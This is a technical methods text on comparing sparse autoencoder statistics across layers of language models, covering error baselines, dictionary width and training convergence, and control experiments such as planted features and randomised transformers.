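Holding this score at 98% means allowing a delta LM loss of $0.02Z$, so the permitted error scales with $Z$. Suppose two layers have the same curve, $\Delta = 3k^{-0.8}$, but zeroing raises the loss by 10 nats at one and 2 nats at the other. The first layer is allowed a delta LM loss of 0.2, which takes about 30 latents. The second is allowed only 0.04, which takes about 221. The second layer therefore looks more than seven times as dense, although both dictionaries raise the loss by the same amount at every L0.

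The baseline can also reverse a ranking of sites. In another invented example, zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 8 nats, and replacing it with its reconstruction raises the loss by 0.20. For an MLP output, the corresponding increases are 0.1 and 0.02. The residual stream scores 97.5% and the MLP output 80%, even though the residual stream's reconstruction raises the loss ten times as much. Using the mean activation instead of zero is a less artificial baseline, but $Z$ still differs across sites. Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the residual stream with its mean affects the loss far more than replacing a single sublayer's output with its mean.

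An autoencoder can score highly and still cause a large loss of capability. The GPT-4 autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% but raised the loss as much as cutting training compute by 90% would. The score is measured relative to zeroing the residual stream, which raises the loss far more. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats per token, for example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, which can easily be the difference in loss between a large model and a much smaller one.

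Gao and colleagues recommend the compute figure as the more natural measure. It helps in comparing model sizes because it relates the damage to the performance of better or worse models in the same family. But it requires a series of models trained in the same way, and its baseline also changes between families. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.15 nats in one family and by 0.25 in another. A delta LM loss of 0.15 then corresponds to a tenfold reduction in compute in the first and a fourfold reduction in the second. Papers should therefore always give the original loss, the loss with the reconstruction and the loss with the baseline, so that readers can calculate any of these scores.

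### Matching the rule to the claim

| Claim about layer A compared with layer B | Hold equal | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations are harder to rebuild with a fixed number of latents | L0 | FVU |
| It has more active features | FVU, at several targets | L0 |
| The model needs more of its latents to predict text | Delta LM loss | L0 |
| It gains more from each extra latent | L0 | Slope of the sparsity-error curve |

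For a claim about model size, the researcher can use the same rules but should also report the compute figure if a suitable series of models exists. Loss recovered isn't in the table because holding it equal allows a different amount of damage at each layer.

Whatever the claim, the paper should show the whole sparsity-error curve for each layer, with FVU and delta LM loss on separate plots. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this for three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several dictionaries with L0 values between 20 and 200 when testing a new method, and that range is also a sensible start for comparing layers. The paper should list the L0, penalty and errors of every dictionary, mark which values are interpolated and say where any curves cross.

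A lower curve of error against L0 doesn't prove that a dictionary's latents match the model's features better. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. In their tests, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of detail, had worse curves than TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders but kept separate concepts in separate latents better.

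Many published comparisons have only one dictionary per layer. These can still support a conclusion if the widths and training match and one dictionary has both a lower L0 and a lower error than the other. Error falls as L0 rises, so the first dictionary's error curve must be lower everywhere between the two L0 values. In the earlier table of three Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, layer 9 has a lower L0 and a lower FVU than layer 35, so by this measure it is easier to reconstruct in that range. Layer 21 has less error than layer 9 but uses 13 more latents, and without more dictionaries a reader can't tell whether the extra latents account for the lower error.

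## Matching dictionary width and training

A comparison of two layers is fair only if their dictionaries have the same number of latents and are about equally close to convergence. Width is easy to match because the researcher sets it, but convergence is harder to match because wider dictionaries need more training and dictionaries learn more slowly on some layers than on others.

### What width does to the counts

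The mean firing rate is L0 divided by the width. At an L0 of 50, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 524,288 latents lowers the rate from 0.31% to 0.0095%, even though the model is unchanged.

Lieberum and colleagues plotted the distribution of firing rates for dictionaries with 16,384 to 524,288 latents. All were trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the same sparsity penalty and had an L0 of about 50. As the width grew, most of the distribution moved towards lower rates, but a cluster of latents that fired very often remained.

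One reason for the shift is feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wide one. If a latent that fires on 1% of tokens splits into four that divide those tokens equally, each fires on 0.25%, and L0 stays the same.

The latents that fire most often seem to depend less on width. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same ones in GPT-2 small autoencoders with different numbers of latents. Two track the position in the text and fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens, one responds mainly to the first token and fires on about 30%, and one responds to repetition and fires on about 20%. Together they add about 1.25 to L0. When widths differ, comparing the number of latents above a fixed firing rate, such as 10%, is therefore safer than comparing the mean or peak of the distribution of firing rates.

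Counts of live latents also become less reliable as dictionaries get wider. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of latents' firing rates roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose that curve has a standard deviation of 2 (in natural logarithms) and L0 is 50. With 16,384 latents, about 0.1% fire less than once per million tokens on average. With 524,288 latents, about 10% do, so a test on a million tokens would wrongly count many of them as dead. In a test on 10 million tokens, fewer than 1% of the wider dictionary's latents would be expected to fire less than once.

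Width also affects the error, so it affects any comparison made at equal error. With 64 active latents, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives an FVU of 47% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 37% for one of 131,072. The wider dictionary needs only about 17 active latents to reach 47%. At equal error, the same layer would therefore appear nearly four times as dense with the narrower dictionary as with the wider one.

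For models of different sizes, equal width could mean the same number of latents or the same number per dimension of the residual stream. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 7.1 latents per dimension in Gemma 2 2B but only 4.6 in Gemma 2 9B. Matching the 2B ratio in the 9B model would take about 25,500 latents. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error at $k = 32$, so an equal count puts the larger model at a disadvantage. An equal ratio may not remove that disadvantage, because the number of features may not grow in proportion to $d_{\text{model}}$. It is best to report the comparison at several widths and check whether the conclusion changes.

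### Wider dictionaries need more tokens

Gao and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders of different widths until the error had almost stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew with width $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so doubling the width took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. The individual fits were noisy, partly because the number of tokens depends on the learning rate and they tried only a few. They add that the trend can't continue forever, because if tokens grow more slowly than width, the number of tokens that train each latent eventually approaches zero.

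Lieberum and colleagues increased their training budget more slowly than this. They used 4 billion tokens for 16,384 latents, 8 billion for every width from 32,768 to 524,288, and 16 billion for 1,048,576. Zaher and colleagues estimated how far this leaves the widest dictionaries from convergence. They took 4 billion tokens as the budget for 16,384 latents and applied the GPT-4 exponent:

$$4\text{ billion} \times \left(\frac{1{,}048{,}576}{16{,}384}\right)^{0.65} = 4\text{ billion} \times 64^{0.65} \approx 60\text{ billion}$$

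The actual budget of 16 billion is about a quarter of that. The same calculation for the other widths gives the following shares, with the average number of times each latent fires during training at an L0 of 50:

| Width | Tokens used | Estimated tokens to converge | Share of estimate | Firings per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% | 12.2 million |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 6 billion | 127% | 12.2 million |
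| 65,536 | 8 billion | 10 billion | 81% | 6.1 million |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15 billion | 52% | 3.1 million |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 24 billion | 33% | 1.5 million |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% | 0.8 million |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% | 0.8 million |

By this estimate, the dictionaries with 524,288 latents are even further from convergence than those with a million. The figures are rough because they assume that 4 billion tokens are enough for the narrowest dictionaries, and that an exponent measured with TopK on GPT-4 holds for JumpReLU on Gemma 2. With the GPT-2 exponent, the widest dictionaries would need about 48 billion tokens, three times the actual budget.

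The released dictionaries show some signs of undertraining. A wider dictionary can match a narrower one by leaving its extra latents inactive, so with enough training its error at a given L0 should be no higher than the narrower one's. Yet in layers 0 and 1 of Gemma 2 9B, Zaher and colleagues measured a higher error with 131,072 latents than with 16,384 at an L0 of 50. When they fitted error curves at six layers where more widths were available, they also dropped some points because the error rose with width or fell implausibly. Most of the dropped points came from the two largest widths. The evaluation text differed from the training text, which may explain part of these anomalies.

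This schedule distorts comparisons between widths more than between layers, because dictionaries of a given width train on the same number of tokens at every layer. Even so, those dictionaries will be equally converged only if they learn at the same speed.

### How undertraining shows itself

Dead latents are the most visible sign of incomplete training. Templeton and colleagues trained a 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 65% of its latents were dead. They had chosen the number of training steps to minimise the loss for a fixed compute budget, without requiring convergence. They expected that better training methods could reduce the number of dead latents.

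Gao and colleagues found two methods that reduce the number of dead latents. They initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. Without these methods, up to 90% of latents died in a test with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. With them, only 7% were dead in an autoencoder of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

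That autoencoder had not converged either, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train it beyond 40 billion tokens. A low share of dead latents therefore doesn't prove that training is complete, and a high share may reflect the training recipe more than the number of tokens. We can learn almost nothing about the two language models by comparing the 65% of latents that were dead on Claude 3 Sonnet with the 7% on GPT-4.

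Dead latents reduce a dictionary's effective width. If 65% of a dictionary's 131,072 latents are dead, about 46,000 remain. According to the GPT-4 formula, a fully trained dictionary of that smaller size has an FVU of 42% at $k = 64$, compared with 37% for one with all 131,072 latents alive. If one layer's dictionary has more dead latents than another's, that layer will look harder to reconstruct even though the nominal widths match.

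Latents that are alive but poorly trained also raise the error. In a TopK autoencoder this is the main effect, because $k$ fixes L0. With a sparsity penalty, L0 can also change. Suppose a latent's direction has cosine 0.8 with the feature it is learning. Switching it on for a feature of strength $a$ then removes only $0.64a^2$ of the squared error, so under an L0 penalty the cut-off rises from $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to $\sqrt{\lambda}/0.8$. In the earlier example with 200 exponentially distributed coefficients, this would raise the cut-off from 2 to 2.5 and lower L0 from 27 to 16.

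Undertraining can also push L0 up. If one latent captures only part of a feature, others may fire to capture the rest. JumpReLU thresholds may also still be rising, since Lieberum and colleagues start them all at 0.001. A researcher therefore can't correct for undertraining by assuming that it always shifts L0 in the same direction.

Some properties of a dictionary develop late in training. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, latents that did well on Gao and colleagues' prediction test for single latents began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, and scores kept improving as training continued.

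### Total training and unique data

A token budget can mean the total number of activations processed during training or the number of distinct activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied these separately. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using four widths and three total budgets. For each combination, they either used fresh activations throughout or stored a smaller set and replayed it up to 128 times. They scored the 96 resulting runs by explained variance on a million held-out tokens.

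An autoencoder can't learn a feature that is missing from its stored activations, however many times they are replayed. If a feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is absent from $U$ of them is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once per million tokens, this chance is 37% with a million stored activations and about two in a billion with 20 million. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so real data will usually require a larger sample.

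When the dictionaries were trained on 128 million activations, of which only a million were unique, explained variance was 0.580 for the 16K dictionary, 0.587 for 32K and 0.586 for 64K. With fresh activations throughout, it was 0.639, 0.661 and 0.665. Training on too little unique data therefore hid most of the benefit of a wider dictionary.

The scores levelled off above a certain amount of unique data. The table lists the best explained variance at each total budget, and the smallest stored set that came within 0.005 of the best score at the largest budget.

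| Width | 128 million total | 640 million total | 1.28 billion total | Unique activations needed at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20 million |
| 32K | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40 million |
| 64K | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80 million |
| 128K | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160 million |

Each doubling of the width doubled the unique data needed, but the dataset sizes tested were a factor of two apart, so the true relationship could be somewhat different. A similar levelling-off appeared at two other layers and in three sizes of Qwen3.

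A dictionary can have enough unique data and still be undertrained. At a total budget of 640 million activations, the 128K dictionary gained little from more than 80 million unique activations. But doubling the total budget still raised its explained variance from 0.711 to 0.720, which Koriagin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the shorter run was incomplete. The same doubling raised the 16K dictionary's explained variance by less than 0.001. As a result, the measured benefit of going from 16K to 128K latents was 0.034 at the smallest budget and 0.067 at the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the random variation is unknown, but the gain from extra training was clearly larger for the two widest dictionaries.

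Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a formula for the value of replayed data. If training replays each of $U$ unique activations $R$ more times after its first use, the set is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh activations. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly replay loses its value, and doubling the width multiplies it by about 0.69. For example, with $R^* = 10$ and seven replays, the data are worth 75% as much as the same number of fresh activations. With twice the width, they are worth 67%. Two layers trained with the same total budget and the same amount of replay can therefore be compared at one width, but the same replay schedule costs a wider dictionary more.

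The formula is less useful for correcting undertrained results. In their full model, explained variance is the sum of a width term and a separate term in $N_{\text{eff}}$. Without replay, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the total budget, so the model predicts the same gain from doubling the budget at every width. But the best scores in the table rose about ten times as much at 128K as at 16K. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are less accurate for wide, undertrained dictionaries.

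In the 32K and 64K dictionaries, training on more unique data tended to increase feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one that should also have fired. Absorption lowers the general latent's firing rate, so differences in training data could alter firing rates even after the reconstruction error has levelled off.

### Equal tokens, equal compute and equal convergence

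A researcher can match the training of two dictionaries by giving them the same number of tokens, by giving them the same amount of compute, or by training both until they stop improving. Templeton and colleagues note that compute is proportional to the width times the number of training steps when the other settings are fixed. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents converges after 4 billion tokens, and the GPT-4 exponent applies. The three rules then give very different budgets for a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents:

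| Rule | Tokens | Compute relative to the narrow dictionary | Share of tokens needed to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 4 billion | 64 times | 7% |
| Equal compute | 62.5 million | 1 times | 0.1% |
| Equal convergence | 60 billion | 960 times | 100% |

Matching dictionaries by compute is useful for allocating a budget, but it is a poor basis for claims about a model's features. When Templeton and colleagues chose the best width for each compute budget, the number of latents grew somewhat faster than the number of training steps, so larger dictionaries got fewer tokens per latent. Gao and colleagues argue that training for the lowest error per unit of compute is hard to justify for autoencoders, because the latents matter more than the reconstruction.

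If two dictionaries of the same width are trained on different layers of one model, equal tokens also means equal compute, but one dictionary can still be closer to convergence than the other. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for the early layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens to converge, even though their final error was lower. Short training would therefore make the early layers look worse, relative to the late ones, than they would at convergence.

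Short training can reverse the result of a comparison between layers. For example, suppose that after $T$ billion tokens, the FVU is $0.20 + 0.08/T$ at an early layer and $0.25 + 0.02/T$ at a late one. After 1 billion tokens, the early layer has the higher error, at 0.28 compared with 0.27. After 4 billion, it has the lower error, at 0.22 compared with 0.255. If the layer with the higher final error is also the slower one to learn, short training exaggerates the difference instead.

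Dictionaries for larger models may also need more training at the same width, for example if those models represent more rare concepts. A feature that occurs once per million tokens appears only 4,000 times in 4 billion tokens. If its latent needs 20,000 examples, training takes 20 billion tokens. The exponents that Gao and colleagues report describe how training time grows with width, so they don't settle whether larger models need more training at a fixed width. But if a researcher gives the larger model a wider dictionary to match the smaller model's reconstruction error, that dictionary will need more tokens simply because it is wider.

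Matching compute between models gives the larger model's dictionary fewer training tokens, because the compute per token also grows with $d_{\text{model}}$. A dictionary of the same width takes about 1.56 times as much compute per token on Gemma 2 9B as on Gemma 2 2B, so the 9B dictionary would train on 36% fewer tokens, even before counting the compute needed to run the language model itself.

The learning rate affects how much progress training makes on a given number of tokens. For TopK autoencoders, Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate that still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width, so it should be one eighth as high for a dictionary 64 times as wide. Lieberum and colleagues used one rate for all widths. Across the layers and sites of GPT-2 small, the best rate varied by less than a factor of two, so a shared rate is probably less of a problem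 when comparing layers than when comparing widths.

Researchers still compare dictionaries trained on very different numbers of tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) covers BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens, as well as Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 80 to 320 times as many. The paper also trains its new method on 50 million tokens, which matches BatchTopK, but a difference between the new method and Gemma Scope could come from the number of training tokens, the method or both.

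### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They say they largely kept the original training method and describe only the differences. Their training section gives no new token budget, which suggests that the old schedule still applies, though they don't confirm this. If so, the dictionaries with about 262,000 latents, which now cover every layer, were trained on about a third of the tokens they need by the estimate above.

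Other parts of the training recipe changed. McDougall and colleagues replaced the original penalty with one that pulls L0 towards a target, so they now choose L0 in advance. They raised the penalty gradually over 50,000 steps (about 205 million tokens) instead of 10,000 (about 41 million). They also added a penalty on latents that fire too often, which eliminated those with a firing rate above 10%.

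Because of that last change, the firing rates of the two releases can't be compared. Only the Gemma 2 dictionaries have a cluster of latents that fire very often, but the new penalty is enough to explain this difference. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the Gemma 3 dictionaries were also trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce feature absorption, and this loss could also change the firing rates.

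The new release is better suited to comparing model sizes within Gemma 3, because all five sizes have dictionaries with the same widths and L0 targets. The widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, cover only four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models need more care, because the tuned models' dictionaries have had more training. McDougall and colleagues made them by training the base models' dictionaries further on chat data.

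### A convergence test

To test for convergence, a researcher can train each layer's dictionary on $T$, $2T$ and $4T$ tokens and keep everything else the same. Each should be a complete run, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run can look worse than a finished run on the same number of tokens. This can happen when the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of training, as it does in the schedule Koriagin and colleagues use.

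If each doubling of the budget shrinks the next improvement by a constant factor, the error with unlimited training would be

$$E_\infty = E_{4T} - \frac{(E_{2T} - E_{4T})^2}{(E_T - E_{2T}) - (E_{2T} - E_{4T})}$$

Here is an invented example for two layers with the same width and the same L0:

| Training tokens | FVU at layer A | FVU at layer B |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| $2T$ | 0.280 | 0.272 |
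| $4T$ | 0.270 | 0.271 |
| Projected limit | 0.260 | 0.2705 |

At the largest training budget, the two layers look the same. But layer A is still improving by 0.010 per doubling and layer B by only 0.001, so the researcher can't yet conclude that they are equally hard to reconstruct. Projecting further improvement from these figures is very sensitive to noise, so it can't replace more training. If runs with different random seeds vary by 0.002, layer B's improvements could be chance. A reasonable rule is to keep doubling the budget until the last improvement at each layer is much smaller than the difference between the layers.

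The researcher should apply the same test to every statistic in the claim. With a sparsity penalty, this means checking that L0 has stopped changing at a fixed $\lambda$. To compare live counts and firing rates, the researcher should use the same evaluation tokens for every run, and enough to detect rare latents. If training replays stored activations, the researcher should also double the number of unique activations while holding the total, including repeats, fixed.

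A researcher using released dictionaries can train a few of them further on the same kind of text and check whether the statistics change. If that takes too much compute, it is usually best to use the narrowest width available at every layer. For Gemma 2, that width is 16,384 latents. Of the widths released for every layer, it had the most training relative to the estimated amount required.

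## Controls that separate a real difference from an artefact

Matching the normalisation, penalty, width and training of two dictionaries removes only the confounds the researcher thought of. Controls can expose others by running the same pipeline on data where the researcher already knows what should happen. The control that needs the least compute requires training one extra dictionary, and the one that needs the most takes about as much as training a new dictionary for every layer.

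### Rescaling one layer

The first check is to multiply all of one layer's activations by a constant $c$ and retrain the dictionary with the same settings. Scaling doesn't change the features, so L0, the firing rates and FVU should stay the same. If L0 changes, it partly measures the length of the activation vectors.

For a pipeline that doesn't normalise activations, the most informative scaling factor $c$ is the ratio between the two layers' activation norms. Suppose L0 is 30 at an early layer and 110 at a late layer whose vectors are 4.9 times as long. If multiplying the early activations by 4.9 raises their L0 to 95, scale alone could explain most of the gap.

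If the pipeline divides the inputs by their norm, multiplying them by a constant $c$ should not affect the results, and the test only checks the code. Making $c$ a power of two helps because the normalised inputs are then identical to the last bit. Any large change in the results means that some step still uses raw units, such as a fixed threshold for excluding tokens with very large norms. TopK fixes L0, so the researcher should look at FVU and the firing rates instead.

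Multiplying all activations by a constant changes only their scale, so statistics meant to be comparable across layers and model sizes should stay the same. A pipeline can pass this test and still give misleading results because of tokens with very large activations, a shared mean or a dominant direction.

### Repeating with different seeds

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different random seeds will differ slightly, so a difference between layers has to be larger than that to count as real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, separated this training noise from evaluation noise, which comes from scoring the same dictionary with different seeds. He calculated that if five evaluations have standard deviation $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

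Training noise was often the bigger problem. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly separated the four variants, and on nine metrics a different variant scored best with each seed. Those seven included the four reconstruction measures, which is encouraging for comparisons of FVU. Researchers still have to measure how much L0 and firing rates vary across seeds.

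If each layer has $m$ training seeds and the spread is the same at both, the smallest significant difference between the two averages is

$$t_{0.025,\,2(m-1)}\; s\,\sqrt{2/m}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's distribution. This gives $4.30s$ for two seeds, $2.27s$ for three and $1.46s$ for five. The third seed nearly halves the threshold, so three is a sensible minimum. More seeds can't remove a bias, however. If the penalty is effectively weaker at one layer, it will be weaker with every seed.

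### Planted features

A researcher can also build artificial activations from known features and check whether the pipeline recovers their density. It is important to vary the features' strength and number separately, as the table does for the earlier example of perpendicular features with exponentially distributed strengths. The penalty is the same in every row, and its cut-off is twice the mean strength in the first row.

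| Planted data | L0, raw activations | L0, scaled to unit norm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 active features | 27 | 27 |
| 200 active features, four times as strong | 121 | 27 |
| 400 active features | 54 | 24 |
| 400 active features, four times as strong | 243 | 24 |

The raw pipeline detects the doubling in density but can't distinguish it from a change in scale. The normalised pipeline is unaffected by scale, so it would pass a rescaling test. But dividing by the norm can hide a real difference, and here L0 even falls when density doubles. With a cut-off a quarter as high, the normalised L0 would rise from 121 to 197, which is still less than double. Comparing L0 at equal FVU would recover the factor of two exactly.

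Real features are correlated and overlap, so the planted ones should be too. The standard model in *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together. A few features fire often and most fire rarely. (Synthetic data also serve as a check in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) and, in the form of curved surfaces, in the work of Zaher and colleagues.)

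A correct L0 doesn't show that the latents match the features. In one control, Chanin gave an autoencoder random weights and tuned its threshold until L0 was about 25, the same as in a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

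This was a hard test because 20 active features in 100 dimensions give noise of about 0.45 against a signal of 1, by the interference formula in the first section, while 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.29. The failure might be milder on real activations, but nobody can check this directly, because a planted test covers only the kinds of structure the researcher planted.

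### Gaussian data with the same covariance

Some differences between layers come from how the variance is spread across directions and need no sparse features at all. To measure this, a researcher can replace each activation with a random vector

$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\Sigma$ are the layer's mean and covariance matrix and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. These copies keep the layer's mean, root-mean-square norm and dominant directions, but lose any sparse structure beyond them.

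Covariance alone can produce a large gap in L0. Suppose two layers have no sparse features, and one spreads a total variance of 1 evenly over 100 directions while the other spreads it over 25. The standard deviation in each direction is then 0.1 at the first layer and 0.2 at the second. If the dictionary has a latent for each direction and its opposite, a cut-off of 0.1 gives an L0 of about 32 at the first layer and 15 at the second.

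A difference that appears in the real data but not in the Gaussian copies must come from something other than the mean and covariance, possibly feature density. A rare feature that fires on a share $p$ of tokens with strength $a$ adds about $pa^2$ to the variance, so making features fire four times as often at half the strength leaves the covariance almost unchanged. Two layers could therefore differ fourfold in density and have nearly identical Gaussian copies.

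If the copies differ as much as the real layers do, the result is ambiguous, because a layer with more features may also spread its variance over more directions, so the covariance can contain part of a real difference. The copies lack tokens with extreme norms, and a few such tokens can dominate the covariance, so the researcher should exclude those tokens first.

Another useful control is to compare each layer with its own Gaussian copy. Zaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. Doubling the autoencoder's width lowered the error by about 3% on the noise, compared with 16% on activations from GPT-2 small. If a layer behaves much like its Gaussian copy, its L0 provides little evidence about sparse features.

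Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on real activations but restricted the dictionary. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These autoencoders lost only about 6% of the explained variance, and their latents were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary autoencoders. The restriction still leaves some room for learning, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat good reconstruction as proof that training found the model's features.

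### A transformer with random weights

A difference between layers can be real and still have nothing to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
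- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation

They trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version, with $k = 32$ and 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream. They then had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder, and scored how well the explanation predicted which tokens the latent fired on, with 0.5 as chance.

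The scores for trained and randomised models were close, especially in the largest model, while the version with random embeddings scored near chance. In one fully randomised model, a latent that fired on the word "vegetables" scored 0.96. Explained variance was also broadly similar in trained and randomised models. The results held with a billion tokens and with other widths and values of $k$, but Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several seeds only for the smallest model.

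Heap and colleagues found that reconstruction error tended to fall with depth in the randomised models as well as the trained ones, so such a fall isn't evidence of learning. Interpretability scores also rose with model size in the randomised models. They suspect this happened because larger models had wider dictionaries, which could have more specific latents.

One statistic, how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. This spread increased with depth only in the trained models. In the randomised models, latents responded to one or a few tokens even in late layers.

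A random network plausibly preserves sparse structure. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $D$ contains the feature directions and $z$ is sparse, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but not the number of active features. Random networks may also make data look sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed planted data and Gaussian data through a small random network, the outputs looked almost equally sparse, although the inputs were very different.

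A model with randomised weights can serve as a baseline for claims about learning. Suppose the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) falls from 0.30 to 0.20 between two layers of the trained model and from 0.30 to 0.22 between the same layers of the randomised one. Most of the fall in the trained model could then come from the architecture and the text. Subtracting one fall from the other gives only a rough estimate of the effect of learning, because training also changes the activation norms and covariance. Replacing the trained weights with noise of the same variance gives a better baseline here than using the weights at initialisation, which can have very different sizes from the trained ones.

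Heap and colleagues fixed $k$, so their study can't show whether L0 differs between trained and random models. Testing that would require a sparsity penalty or a comparison at equal FVU. Delta LM loss doesn't help, because a randomised model predicts text badly with or without the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues also emphasise that their results don't show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

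### One dictionary for all layers

Separate dictionaries can differ in their number of dead latents and in how close they are to convergence. Lawson and colleagues avoided these differences by training a single TopK autoencoder on residual stream vectors from all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. This takes about as much compute as training one dictionary per layer on the same text. On the three smallest Pythia models, the shared dictionary reconstructed each layer about as well as a dictionary trained on that layer alone.

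The shared dictionary is a fair standard only if the layers use the same latents. If each latent fired at only one layer, the dictionary would amount to several separate dictionaries of unknown widths. Lawson and colleagues found that 54–88% of the variance in the layer at which latents fired was within individual latents, so most latents were active at a range of layers. On any one token, though, a latent usually fired at only one or a few layers.

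Because $k$ was 32 for every layer and token, L0 was 32 in every layer. Researchers can use this method to compare reconstruction error between layers, or which latents each layer uses, but not how many latents are active. To compare L0 as well, they could scale every layer to the same norm and apply BatchTopK to batches that mix the layers. This would fix only the average L0 over all layers, so individual layers could differ.

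Scale can still affect a comparison after the activations are standardised. Lawson and colleagues standardised theirs and used FVU as the main loss, but their extra loss for reviving dead latents used raw squared error, which is largest at the last layer. In their widest dictionaries, the last layer's FVU rose along with the number of dead latents, and they attribute this to scale. A shared dictionary may also favour layers that resemble many others, because those layers' features appear in more of the training data.

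### Neighbouring layers are not independent samples

The 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B aren't 26 independent observations. Each layer adds a fairly small update to the residual stream, so adjacent layers contain much of the same information. Lawson and colleagues found that activations at adjacent layers were more similar in larger models.

Zaher and colleagues measured how quickly error falls with dictionary width at each layer. Between one layer and the next, this exponent had a correlation of 0.96 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.99 in Gemma 2 9B. For a series of $N$ values with correlation $\rho$ between neighbours, a common estimate of the number of independent values is

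$$N_{\text{ind}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $N = 26$ and $\rho = 0.96$, this gives about 0.5. A value below 1 has no literal meaning, but it shows that the layers form one smooth curve, and almost any two smooth curves will look correlated. A standard significance test would treat each layer as an independent observation.

Contiguous-block cross-validation tests whether a pattern extends to layers left out of the fit. Zaher and colleagues split the layers into four blocks of neighbours, fitted their model on three blocks and predicted the fourth. In a stricter version, they also left out the layer on either side of the predicted block. On Gemma 2 2B, a fourth-degree polynomial in depth had an $R^2$ of 0.94 when fitted to all the layers, but −5.87 on held-out blocks and −17.70 in the stricter version. A negative $R^2$ means that the predictions are worse than predicting the average.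 A model using two measures of the activations' geometry had $R^2$ values of 0.96, 0.86 and 0.83 in the same three cases. Leaving out one layer at a time would be a much weaker test, because the layers on either side nearly determine the held-out value.

A circular-shift test checks whether two layer profiles, such as L0 and norm, line up better than chance. It compares their real match with the matches obtained by shifting one profile by one layer, then two, and so on, with values that run off the end returning at the start. Shifting breaks the alignment between the profiles but keeps each one smooth, apart from an artificial jump where the ends meet. Shuffling the layers would destroy that smoothness and make the real match look more significant than it is.

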